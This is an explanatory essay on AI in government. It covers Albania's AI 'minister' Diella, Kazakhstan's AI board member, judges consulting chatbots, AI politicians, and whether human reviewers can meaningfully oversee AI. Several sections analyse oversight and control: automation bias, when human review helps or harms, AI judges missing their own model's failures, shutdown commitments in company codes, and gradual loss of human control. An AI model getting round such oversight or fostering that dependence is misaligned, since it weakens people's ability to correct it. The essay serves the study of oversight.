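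Rama had Diella address parliament on September 18, during the debate on his programme. Screens showed the avatar, a woman in traditional dress, telling members, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." The opposition, which also disputed the result of that year's election, shouted and banged on desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The opposition Democratic Party said it would challenge the decree in the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the avatar was a political distraction because the opposition was now debating Diella instead of the government's legitimacy.

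#### What Diella did in office

A month after the appointment, DW found that Diella was still greeting visitors to e-Albania and answering simple questions, and found no evidence that it had made any decision as a minister. The technology specialist Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot". The government had not explained what data Diella used, how its code worked or who supervised it.

In late October 2025 Rama said that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants for his party's members of parliament. In early 2026 the actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, took the government to court. Her lawyer told DW that her contract covered a single purpose and no other product. The government said her claim had no basis.

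#### The investigation of AKSHI

On December 16, 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced that they were investigating AKSHI, the agency that had built Diella. A court placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that the case covers 19 tenders worth up to about €59 million. Prosecutors allege that officials chose the winners in advance and inflated the prices, and that a criminal group used threats and violence against competitors. One businessman was allegedly held captive to make him drop a complaint.

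Police arrested the last fugitive in the case on August 26, 2026. A court had approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, though an appeal court later overturned part of the seizure. The allegations remain unproven. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in mid-August that prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

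The case still exposes a weakness in Rama's argument. Even if a program can't be bribed, the people who choose its data, write its instructions and maintain its servers can be, and some AKSHI officials allegedly received cash hidden in a wine box. If Diella ever scores bids, a corrupt official could change the scoring slightly to favour one company in every tender. In Media and Information Agency's *30th Anniversary of Public Procurement in Albania Marks Reflection on Achievements*, Rama promised that any interested party would be able to audit each step and review it by hand. That would be a real safeguard if the auditors could see the system's instructions and didn't depend on AKSHI for access.

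#### The plan in late 2026

Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026) reported in July that Rama expected the AI procurement system to be first tested in 2027 and possibly used from 2028. Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) covered the event on November 17, 2026, where he said the government was ready to start building the system, fourteen months after he had put Diella in charge of tenders.

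The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reproduces the speech. Rama said Diella would assemble a company's paperwork from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect documents. He said it would also oversee the technical specifications, the calculation of maximum prices and the evaluation of bids. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that a second assistant, "Gjoni", will join Diella.

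According to the agency's summary, people will continue to make the decisions. But in Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*, Rama speaks of putting "the entire procurement process into the hands of artificial intelligence", with few humans involved. Both descriptions could turn out to be true, because an official might still sign every contract but have little left to decide if Diella has written the specification, set the maximum price and ranked the bids. Prosecutors believe people corrupted those same steps at AKSHI, so automating them could do a lot of good, or a lot of damage if the system is itself corrupt.

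Rama told the audience that direct negotiation without competition fell from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. This drop came before Diella had handled any tenders, which suggests that Albania can make progress without an AI minister.

### A board member in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, owns the national railway and large stakes in the country's oil and uranium companies. In October 2025 it announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board of directors as a voting member. The fund had trained SKAI on its internal rules and past board decisions.

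Formally, SKAI has more power than Diella because it votes on the board's decisions. But the other directors can outvote it. On a board of nine, for example, its vote would decide the outcome only if the other eight were split four to four. The government, as the fund's only shareholder, can also change the board. Kazakhstan's general company law allows only natural persons to be directors, so someone who lost a vote that SKAI decided would have grounds to challenge it.

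SKAI's analysis may matter more than its vote. If the other directors read its assessment of an investment before they discuss it, the assessment could change several of their votes. Unless the fund publishes SKAI's assessments and the board's votes, outsiders can't tell whether SKAI's conclusions have ever differed from those of the human directors, or whether the directors took them into account.

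### Judges who consult AI

In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether a health insurer could charge for an autistic boy's therapy. He asked ChatGPT whether autistic children were exempt from such fees, and it answered yes. He ruled for the boy and included the exchange in his ruling. Schneier and Sanders describe him as the first judge to use AI publicly in this way. Juan David Gutiérrez, a Colombian professor, then asked ChatGPT the same questions and got different answers.

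Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of August 2024. It found that Padilla had not violated the right to a fair trial, because he had worked out his decision and reasons before he consulted ChatGPT. The court held that AI may support a judge but may not replace human reasoning, and that judges must disclose their use of it and verify its output. It also ordered the body that administers the courts to write guidelines, which appeared that December and apply to judges nationwide.

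In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that had been drafted with undisclosed help from AI. Lawyers had pointed out invented quotations and other serious errors in them. Both judges had signed the orders and had full authority to reject the drafts. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

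The lawyers caught these mistakes because anyone can look up a quotation. They would find it harder to challenge a judge who had asked AI what a vague phrase meant and adopted its answer. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has openly used AI since 2024 for second opinions on the ordinary meaning of words, and in 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., cited ChatGPT in a dissent about what counts as common knowledge. Schneier and Sanders point out that a judge may have no duty to disclose such use. They can accept independent judges choosing their own tools, but worry about one company's product spreading throughout the courts. Every judge would then share that product's errors.

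### Refusing medical treatment

Some of the most consequential software in government helps decide which medical treatments public insurance will cover. About 30 million Americans get their public health insurance, Medicare, through private companies, and Schneier and Sanders write that these companies widely use algorithms to approve or refuse treatments that doctors have recommended. In January 2026 the government began a trial in the part of Medicare that it runs itself, in which technology companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments in advance. The companies earn money when they prevent spending on care they judge wasteful.

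Critics call this a bounty on refusing care. A commenter on Schneier and Sanders's essay says that the trial is limited to six states and selected services, and that a human clinician must review each refusal. Patients can also appeal, and the government can cancel the trial. But a patient too ill or discouraged to appeal will go without the treatment, so a refusal affects her far more than anything Diella has done.

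Schneier and Sanders note that officials could instead use the same technology to approve necessary treatment faster. People chose what the system would reward, and the next administration could choose differently.

### Chatbots as politicians

The philosopher Ted Lechterman's essay *Could AI replace politicians?* (Interaksyon, 2026; first published in The Conversation) describes three possible roles for AI in politics. Chatbots could hold elected office, citizens could send AI agents to negotiate laws for them, or algorithms could rule with no human participation.

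#### Candidates

People have been trying to get chatbots elected since before ChatGPT existed. Supporters of Alisa, a Russian voice assistant, put it forward against Vladimir Putin in 2017, and a New Zealand entrepreneur created a virtual politician called Sam the same year. Neither appeared on a ballot. An artists' collective founded Denmark's Synthetic Party in 2022 with a chatbot as its leader, but the party didn't collect enough signatures to take part in that year's election.

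The "AI candidates" who reached the ballot were people who promised to follow an AI. Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, in 2018 on a promise of policy made by AI, and won about 4,000 votes. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood as "AI Steve", with a chatbot that would discuss policy with voters, and won 179 votes. The same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot named VIC make every decision, and won 327 votes. OpenAI cut off his access during the campaign because its rules forbade such use, and it could have done the same if he had become mayor.

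Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party, failed to win a seat and then announced in September 2025 that an AI would be its leader. A doctoral student assists the AI, and the party said that the AI wouldn't direct members' political activities.

Lechterman sees the appeal of AI politicians that don't want money or glory, never need rest and can talk to everyone at once. However, chatbots invent facts, can be hacked and absorb biases from their data and programmers. He also thinks they are unsuited to the job as it exists, because people expect politicians to supervise staff, bargain with colleagues, care about constituents and take responsibility for their actions. An assistant can already do some of the supervising and bargaining. Responsibility is harder because a chatbot has no career or reputation to lose.

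#### Agents that negotiate for citizens

The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed replacing politicians with AI agents. Each citizen would give an agent their political preferences, and the agents would negotiate with one another and write the laws. Hidalgo hopes this would give people a direct say without requiring them to study every bill.

Lechterman replies that the experts who design the algorithms would become kingmakers. In the ring road example, suppose 60 residents would each gain one point of wellbeing from the road, while 40 would each lose two. If the agents decide by majority, the city builds the road by 60 to 40. If they add up gains and losses, it doesn't, because the total loss of 80 points exceeds the total gain of 60. Even if every agent represented its owner perfectly, the designers' choice between the two rules would determine whether the road was built. Lechterman thinks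 only a vote could make the designers' power legitimate, in which case citizens would again be electing representatives.

#### Rule without people

Lechterman calls the remaining possibility algocracy. Danaher used the same word, but Lechterman means a system in which no humans take part in politics. He writes that few people have argued outright for it and that the technology is still far off. Since his essay appeared in June 2026, Alexander and Bentham's Bulldog have both defended versions of a handover to AI. No government has proposed one. The Emirates and Albania have the most ambitious plans, but both formally leave final decisions to people.

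### What surveys say about AI legislators

In a 2021 survey by IE University, researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to respondents' data.

51% of Europeans were in favour, including 66% of Spaniards, 59% of Italians and 56% of Estonians. Majorities were opposed in Britain (69%), the Netherlands (56%) and Germany (54%). In China 75% supported the idea, while 60% of Americans rejected it. Each country had about 250 participants on average, so the margin of error is roughly six points and the German and Estonian majorities may not be real.

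The wording also makes it easy for people who just want fewer politicians to say yes, and it leaves out who would build the AI and whether voters could remove it. When the same university asked Europeans in 2019 about letting AI make important decisions on running their country, only a quarter were in favour. Taking a few seats away from unpopular politicians seems to appeal to more people than letting AI run the country, although the surveys were two years apart and covered different countries.

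Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so most participants had never talked with a capable assistant. The surveys show dissatisfaction with politicians more clearly than demand for AI rule. If half of Europeans really wanted AI legislators, AI Steve might have received more than 179 votes, although he ran in one of the more sceptical countries.

### AI that helps people take part

Schneier and Sanders want governments to use AI in ways that spread power. Their examples include Make.org, a European organisation that runs large online consultations on subjects such as peace and defence, and Comhairle, a set of open tools for public deliberation. The Scottish Parliament is paying for Comhairle's development.

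AI can help with consultations because officials rarely have time to read thousands of replies carefully. In May 2025 the British government reported that its tool Consult had sorted replies from more than 2,000 people to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, with results nearly identical to those of officials. The officials could check the themes, and they still decided what to do about them. Even when it closely matches officials on the main themes, the tool could still miss an important argument that only one person makes.

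Lechterman favours tools that help people reach agreement, such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It uses the written opinions of a group's members to draft statements that all of them might support. The members rank the drafts and criticise the winner, which the machine then revises. In experiments with more than 5,000 Britons, published in *Science* in 2024, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The machine influences what the group agrees on, but the members can see the text and reject it.

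AI could also make these methods fail. Schneier warned in 2023 that lobbyists could use AI to write and submit huge numbers of comments on proposed laws. He feared that a similar flood of AI-written cases might force courts to use AI to read them. If AI wrote most of the replies to a consultation and also summarised them, officials would learn little about what the public wants. Citizens' assemblies would be harder to flood, because organisers choose a few dozen people at random and know who they are.

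Japan's Team Mirai uses such tools in electoral politics. Its founder, the engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and used an AI version of himself to answer thousands of questions from voters. He came fifth, founded the party the following year and won a seat in the upper house of parliament in July 2025. The party builds software that explains bills in plain language and collects people's views on them. In February 2026 its candidates, all of them human, won 11 seats in the lower house.

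## Can people keep control once institutions depend on AI?

Albania, Kazakhstan and the Emirates all leave final decisions to people. Most laws on AI in government aim for a similar arrangement, in which a program recommends and an official signs. But signing may give the official little control, as it did for the finance chief in "A Friendly Face", who approved emails without knowing why anyone needed them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two tests of whether a person has control, and the finance chief would fail both. The system's behaviour has to respond to the person's reasons, and an investigator must be able to trace the behaviour to somebody who understood it and could have influenced it.

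### Why a human reviewer may not help

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that give people a role in overseeing algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency may be able to avoid the restrictions by having someone rubber-stamp the result. Fourteen rely on officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely, though they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all other relevant factors.

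Green argues that research gives little support to any of these approaches. People tend to accept a program's advice without checking it, which researchers call automation bias. London police officers who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often make the opposite mistake, overruling programs that recommend releasing defendants before trial, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm can make matters worse by increasing people's trust in wrong advice.

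He also thinks that oversight rules protect the wrong people. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline, while the chief and the companies that supplied the system escaped most of the blame.

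Some rules even contradict themselves. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, but it upheld the sentence under appeal partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. A court has no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Green mentions that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors in a tool that predicts neglect. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, apparently by using information the algorithm didn't have. Most of Green's examples involve scores or matches that an official can't easily check. An assistant can quote the page it bases its advice on, so reviewers might do better with it.

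### When people catch an assistant's mistakes

A court in Los Angeles has tried to design an AI assistant whose work people can check. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't reply, the court can issue a "default judgment" for the creditor. Its staff must first check the paperwork against more than a dozen legal requirements, in about four minutes per case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 default judgments the court had granted. Human reviewers working without AI had missed a major defect that should have prevented the judgment in 4% of cases, and in 10% they had let the creditor receive too much money.

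Worledge and colleagues then gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and had them review cases, some with an assistant and some without. The assistant recommended an answer on each requirement and linked it to the relevant lines or tables in the file. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. They also did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

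The students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, which the court's staff don't have. The work also suits a human reviewer unusually well, because checking a highlighted date takes seconds, while it takes a long time to find the date of a last payment in 55 pages. A minister can't check a forecast of farm incomes this way.

People did much worse in a broader test. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions on science, facts, long texts and detecting deception. On the main test set, GPT-5-mini, a small model, answered 68.9% correctly, while the majority answer of the human participants was right 49.9% of the time. A method that chose between the two according to their confidence reached only 69.3%, and the study was too small to show that this gain was real.

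Human participants were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, while the overall scores imply that the reverse was true on about 28%. Letting people overrule the model whenever they disagreed would therefore have spoiled about three times as many answers as it corrected. The difficulty was knowing when to listen to them. On questions about deception, the model's confidence gave no useful indication of whether it was right.

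Xu and colleagues recruited members of the public, and experts might have done better. But professional experience didn't help much in a European Commission experiment with 1,411 bank and HR staff in Italy and Germany. The staff were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair (EU Policy Lab, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, 2025). In interviews, professionals often put their company's interests before fairness, so some reviewers may not be looking for the mistakes legislators want them to catch.

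The way an AI presents its advice seems to affect how well people decide when it is wrong. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people who had to choose the legal provision that a piece of online content might violate. It compared a conventional recommendation and explanation with "evaluative" assistance, which sets out evidence for and against the options. When the AI was wrong, people chose correctly 28 percentage points more often with evaluative assistance. But weighing evidence may slow officials down, and institutions usually buy assistants to save time.

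People and AI can also work well together when the people rarely overrule the AI. In the question-answering contest described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams got 81.7% right, while people alone got just over a third and a randomly chosen AI just over half. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AI suggestions. The people contributed mainly by choosing between the suggestions, which they could not have done with only one.

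### How much a reviewer can add

A simple calculation shows when review makes decisions more accurate. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Reviewers catch and correct a share *c* of its errors, but they also wrongly overrule a share *f* of its correct decisions. Out of all decisions, review corrects *e* × *c* and spoils (1 − *e*) × *f*. It improves accuracy only if it corrects more than it spoils, which means that

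*f* < *ec* / (1 − *e*)

The table applies this to 10,000 decisions by reviewers who catch half of the AI's errors.

| AI's error rate | Wrong decisions | Errors caught | Correct decisions | Share of correct decisions that reviewers can spoil before review does net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 9,000 | 5.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 9,900 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 9,990 | 0.05% |

Human review can start to do more harm than good as an AI improves, even if the reviewers get no worse. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the AI's errors but wrongly overrules one in twenty of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong in one case in ten, the reviewer corrects slightly more errors than they introduce. If it is wrong in one case in a hundred, the reviewer introduces about ten times as many errors as they correct.

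The mammogram study with planted software errors gives an idea of realistic values. By Sánchez's figures, its most experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the software's errors (*c*) and wrongly changed 17.7% of its correct ratings (*f*). At those rates, review improves accuracy only if the software errs in more than 28% of cases. The planted error rate was 30%, so their review helped slightly. If the software had been 90% accurate and the radiologists had behaved the same way, their review would have reduced accuracy to about 79%. Real readers would probably learn to trust better software and overrule it less, but they would then also catch fewer of its errors.

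Even careful reviewers can make a good decision worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who doesn't realise that the AI has already taken a test result into account. She adjusts its diagnosis for the same result, counting it twice.

One remedy is to collect the human judgement before anyone sees the AI's. In the method tested in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. Across ten datasets, this method was right 10.4 percentage points more often than ordinary AI advice when the AI was correct, because people who have already made up their minds often reject good advice. It did not filter out more of the AI's errors, so it lowered *f* but left *c* about the same. The method therefore helps a great deal while the AI is good but gives little protection when it fails.

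#### Reasons to keep reviewers anyway

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the AI errs in only one case in a hundred, but missing an overdose is twenty times as harmful as needlessly delaying a correct prescription, pharmacists who catch half of the overdoses can overrule about 10% of correct prescriptions and still do more good than harm. Review is therefore most useful where the worst mistakes are very harmful and false alarms do little harm.

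Human review can also catch a fault that affects many decisions at once. Suppose an update causes the imaginary ministry's assistant to refuse a subsidy to every farm with two owners, 400 in all, and a reviewer has only a one in ten chance of noticing the mistake in any one file. If reviewers read 20 of these files independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is about 88%, and a single report can be enough to get all 400 refusals corrected. This works only if the reviewers have the authority to stop the system and somebody sends them a suitable sample. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out in its discussion of public services that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the assistant forwards only low-confidence cases, reviewers will never see mistakes made with high confidence.

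A farmer may also want a person to hear his case even if the AI would be right more often. Danaher's demand that people be able to understand and contest public decisions doesn't depend on the reviewer's accuracy, and neither does Estlund's question about what entitles anyone to rule. But an official who silently approves 300 files a day does nothing to make the farmer feel he has had a hearing, whereas an appeals officer who handles three cases a day, meets the applicants and can reverse the result might do a great deal. Once its AI is very accurate, a government that can afford only one of the two should probably choose the appeals officer.

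### What the law already requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and people who explicitly consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

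The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on automated decisions. The ruling came in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a woman a loan on the basis of a score from SCHUFA, which said that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court disagreed, noting that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. If the law treated the score as mere preparation, companies could escape the rule by splitting a decision between them.

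The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. By similar reasoning, the ministry's assistant might be making an automated decision when it recommends refusing a farmer's subsidy and the official almost always agrees. A court would have to decide whether a recommendation in words counts the same way as a score.

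The EU's AI Act goes further for the "high-risk" uses listed in its Annex III, which include certain uses in hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and the courts. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that human overseers can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their outputs, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these duties into questions for employers, such as whether more than one person reviews each case and whether the reviewer can correct a ranking. Awareness may not be enough, since Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

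These duties don't yet apply. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved their start date for the uses listed in Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 14. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that a broader duty remains in force, requiring organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it.

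These rules were not written to cover a minister's private conversations with a chatbot. The AI Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, and a general assistant has no single purpose. An agency that adopts one to rank applicants for benefits could become legally responsible for it as a high-risk system. But an official who uses her own phone to ask an assistant for a second opinion may leave no record that the agency or a court could find.

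| Rule | When it applies | Would it reach an official who informally consults a general assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Since May 2018 | Possibly, if the decision significantly affects a particular person and the official relies heavily on the answer |
| AI Act, duty to support staff's understanding of AI | Since February 2025 | Probably, if she uses it for work, but the duty falls on her employer and doesn't restrict what she asks |
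| AI Act, Article 14, for uses in Annex III | From December 2, 2027 | Only for listed uses, such as deciding on benefits or helping a judge to interpret the law |
| AI Act, Article 14, for regulated products | From August 2, 2028 | No |

General policy falls almost entirely outside these rules. If Kristersson asks ChatGPT whether Sweden should do the opposite of what he has planned, he isn't deciding about a particular person, and advising a prime minister isn't listed in Annex III. European law therefore gives a rejected borrower more protection against an AI's influence than it gives voters whose government follows a chatbot on taxes or defence. Parliaments can partly fill this gap by questioning ministers about the advice they receive, but only if they know the advice exists.

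### Safeguards inside institutions

Green wants to move the burden from the official who signs to the agency that buys the system. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify its use in writing and show through experiments that people can oversee it as planned. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the council has discussed it in public and approved it. People would thus decide whether a ministry should depend on a system at all, which is much easier to do early than after ten years of use.

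*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers what happens if AI becomes at least as good as people at every kind of decision. It borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while the state and society keep each other in check. AI could upset this balance in either direction. A government with tireless AI officials could watch everyone and enforce every rule, including those that people tolerate only because officials use discretion. In 2022, for example, American regulators made Tesla recall software that let cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. The state could also lose the ability to govern companies and private groups if they adopt AI much faster than it does.

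Hammond imagined the second outcome in an earlier scenario, the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). In it, the American government has passed so many functions to contractors by the late 2030s that it cannot build its own computing infrastructure.

Bullock and colleagues recommend structures that combine AI with human judgement, research into how models reach their answers, and exercises that test how institutions would handle possible failures. Like Davidson and colleagues, they warn that obedient AI can concentrate power in the few people who control it. But the structures Bullock and colleagues recommend rely partly on people checking AI that outperforms them, and the paper gives no measure of how well that would work. More specific safeguards would help make this measurable.

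#### People who still do the work

If the ministry of agriculture had kept the fifteen analysts and had them make their own forecasts, it could have seen where people still add something. *Man and machine* suggests that the ministry should look at each analyst's results as well as the average, since a few judges beat the algorithm while others made its advice worse.

The ministry should also measure how well its reviewers catch errors. Airports test their security staff by adding images of fake weapons to scans of real luggage. A ministry could similarly plant mistakes among the assistant's recommendations, then count how many the reviewers caught and how many sound recommendations they rejected. It would have to repeat the test because reviewers' habits can change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes judges in Kentucky who adjusted to the recommendations of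 a new risk tool but later drifted back to their old habits.

#### More than one supplier

Assistants from several companies can find more mistakes than one can. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked a range of AI systems to review them. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

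A model also seems to be a poor judge of its own work. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), AI judges assessed how well AI agents had done simulated office jobs. Relative to other judges of the same work, each judge's detection rate was 24 to 33 percentage points lower for its own model's failures than for other models' failures. A ministry should therefore have a rival developer's model check its main assistant. It should also expect more false alarms, which Litvak didn't count and which somebody has to investigate.

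#### Records of advice

If the ministry logs every question, answer and final decision, an auditor can see how often officials depart from the advice and whether they were right to do so. A farmer's lawyer could use the same records to argue that the official had relied heavily on the assistant. *Beyond accuracy* recommends that public bodies also record who justifies an assessment, who can examine it and what triggers action. Bullock and colleagues mention a tax department that shows why the last of these matters. Its AI identified bogus firms, and inspectors confirmed that they didn't exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the findings and often delayed.

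Logs have a drawback, because an official who knows that journalists may read her questions to the assistant might stop asking naive ones or switch to a private account. The ministry could reduce this problem by giving auditors immediate access but releasing records of general advice only after some years.

#### Expiry dates and practice without the system

A legislature can set an expiry date on the assistant's authority, and voters might do the same for an AI government, but renewal can become routine. The US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, made most of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing others until they lapsed in 2020. If letting the assistant's authority expire would leave nobody to pay farmers next month, legislators would almost certainly renew it.

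An expiry date is therefore useful only if there is a working alternative. Years after dropping navigation by the stars, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching it in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. In May 2021 a cyberattack forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems, and hospitals went back to pen and paper. They cancelled many appointments and took months to recover, but doctors and nurses still knew how to treat patients.

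The ministry could find out what it can still do without its assistant by switching it off for one unannounced week each year. *CoworkerBench* suggests what such a test might measure. People doing its simulated office jobs alone met 39.6% of the requirements, and an assistant raised this by about 20 percentage points. If the ministry's score without the assistant fell every year, it would learn, while it still had time to hire, that it was losing the ability to take the work back. But a week is too short to show whether anyone can still make a ten-year forecast, and some systems, such as those that defend against cyberattacks, may be too dangerous to switch off even for a day.

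Parliament or an auditor would probably have to insist on these measures, because they all cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Companies would need a law that makes their competitors pay for them too.

### What companies and governments have promised

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the AI company Anthropic treats giving AIs irrevocable, high-stakes power as a much larger step than gradually letting them do more on their own. It wants to avoid giving them such power for now wherever possible. It also tells Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight or help anyone seize power illegitimately.

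Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models puts human control above capability and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft would require models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it appeared in September.

Outsiders can read these documents but can't compel a company to keep them unchanged, and training may not produce the behaviour they describe. The documents also do little to prevent a gradual loss of control. If Claude drafted the ministry's letters, compared its subsidy schemes and never resisted being switched off, it would follow every line of Anthropic's constitution, even as the last analysts who could do this work themselves retired.

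California's SB 53 makes some of AI developers' safety promises legally enforceable. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

#### Limits on capability

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on November 30, 2026 that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to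 the words that actually come next.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's figures and offered to work together, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies could stay below a limit on text prediction while still improving their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks. That training produces agents that act, so a badly chosen limit might speed up the development that worries people most. For now the limits are a proposal, and nobody can enforce them.

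#### Who could check

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, explain why companies that sincerely want to slow down may still race. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for slower progress and promised independent evaluators lasting access to Anthropic's systems, similar to an employee's. Altman made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and settles for a hare only if he doubts that the others will stay.

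Suppose, as a made-up example, that a joint slowdown is worth 10 points to each company, racing is worth 3, and slowing down while another company races is worth nothing. A company should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all the others will too. If it has two competitors, each with an independent 60% chance of keeping its word, the chance that both slow down is 36%, so it slows down. With a third such competitor, the chance falls to 22%, so it races, even though each competitor is as likely to keep its word as before.

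Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies need assurance more than coercion. Evaluators can provide some of it, but a competitor or foreign government would have no reason to trust their results if the companies hired them and set the thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of the companies and national governments. Such an assembly could say with some authority what risks people are willing to accept. But it could not inspect a data centre in Texas or Guizhou unless the government there allowed it, and it would need experts, and perhaps AI assistants, to explain the evaluators' findings.

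Governments could enforce limits, but the two most important ones, the United States and China, have so far agreed on very little in writing. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, China wrote in its account of the meeting that AI should always remain under human control. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. Even a signed text would need to define involvement, because an officer who has eight seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI is involved in the decision, as was the Detroit detective.
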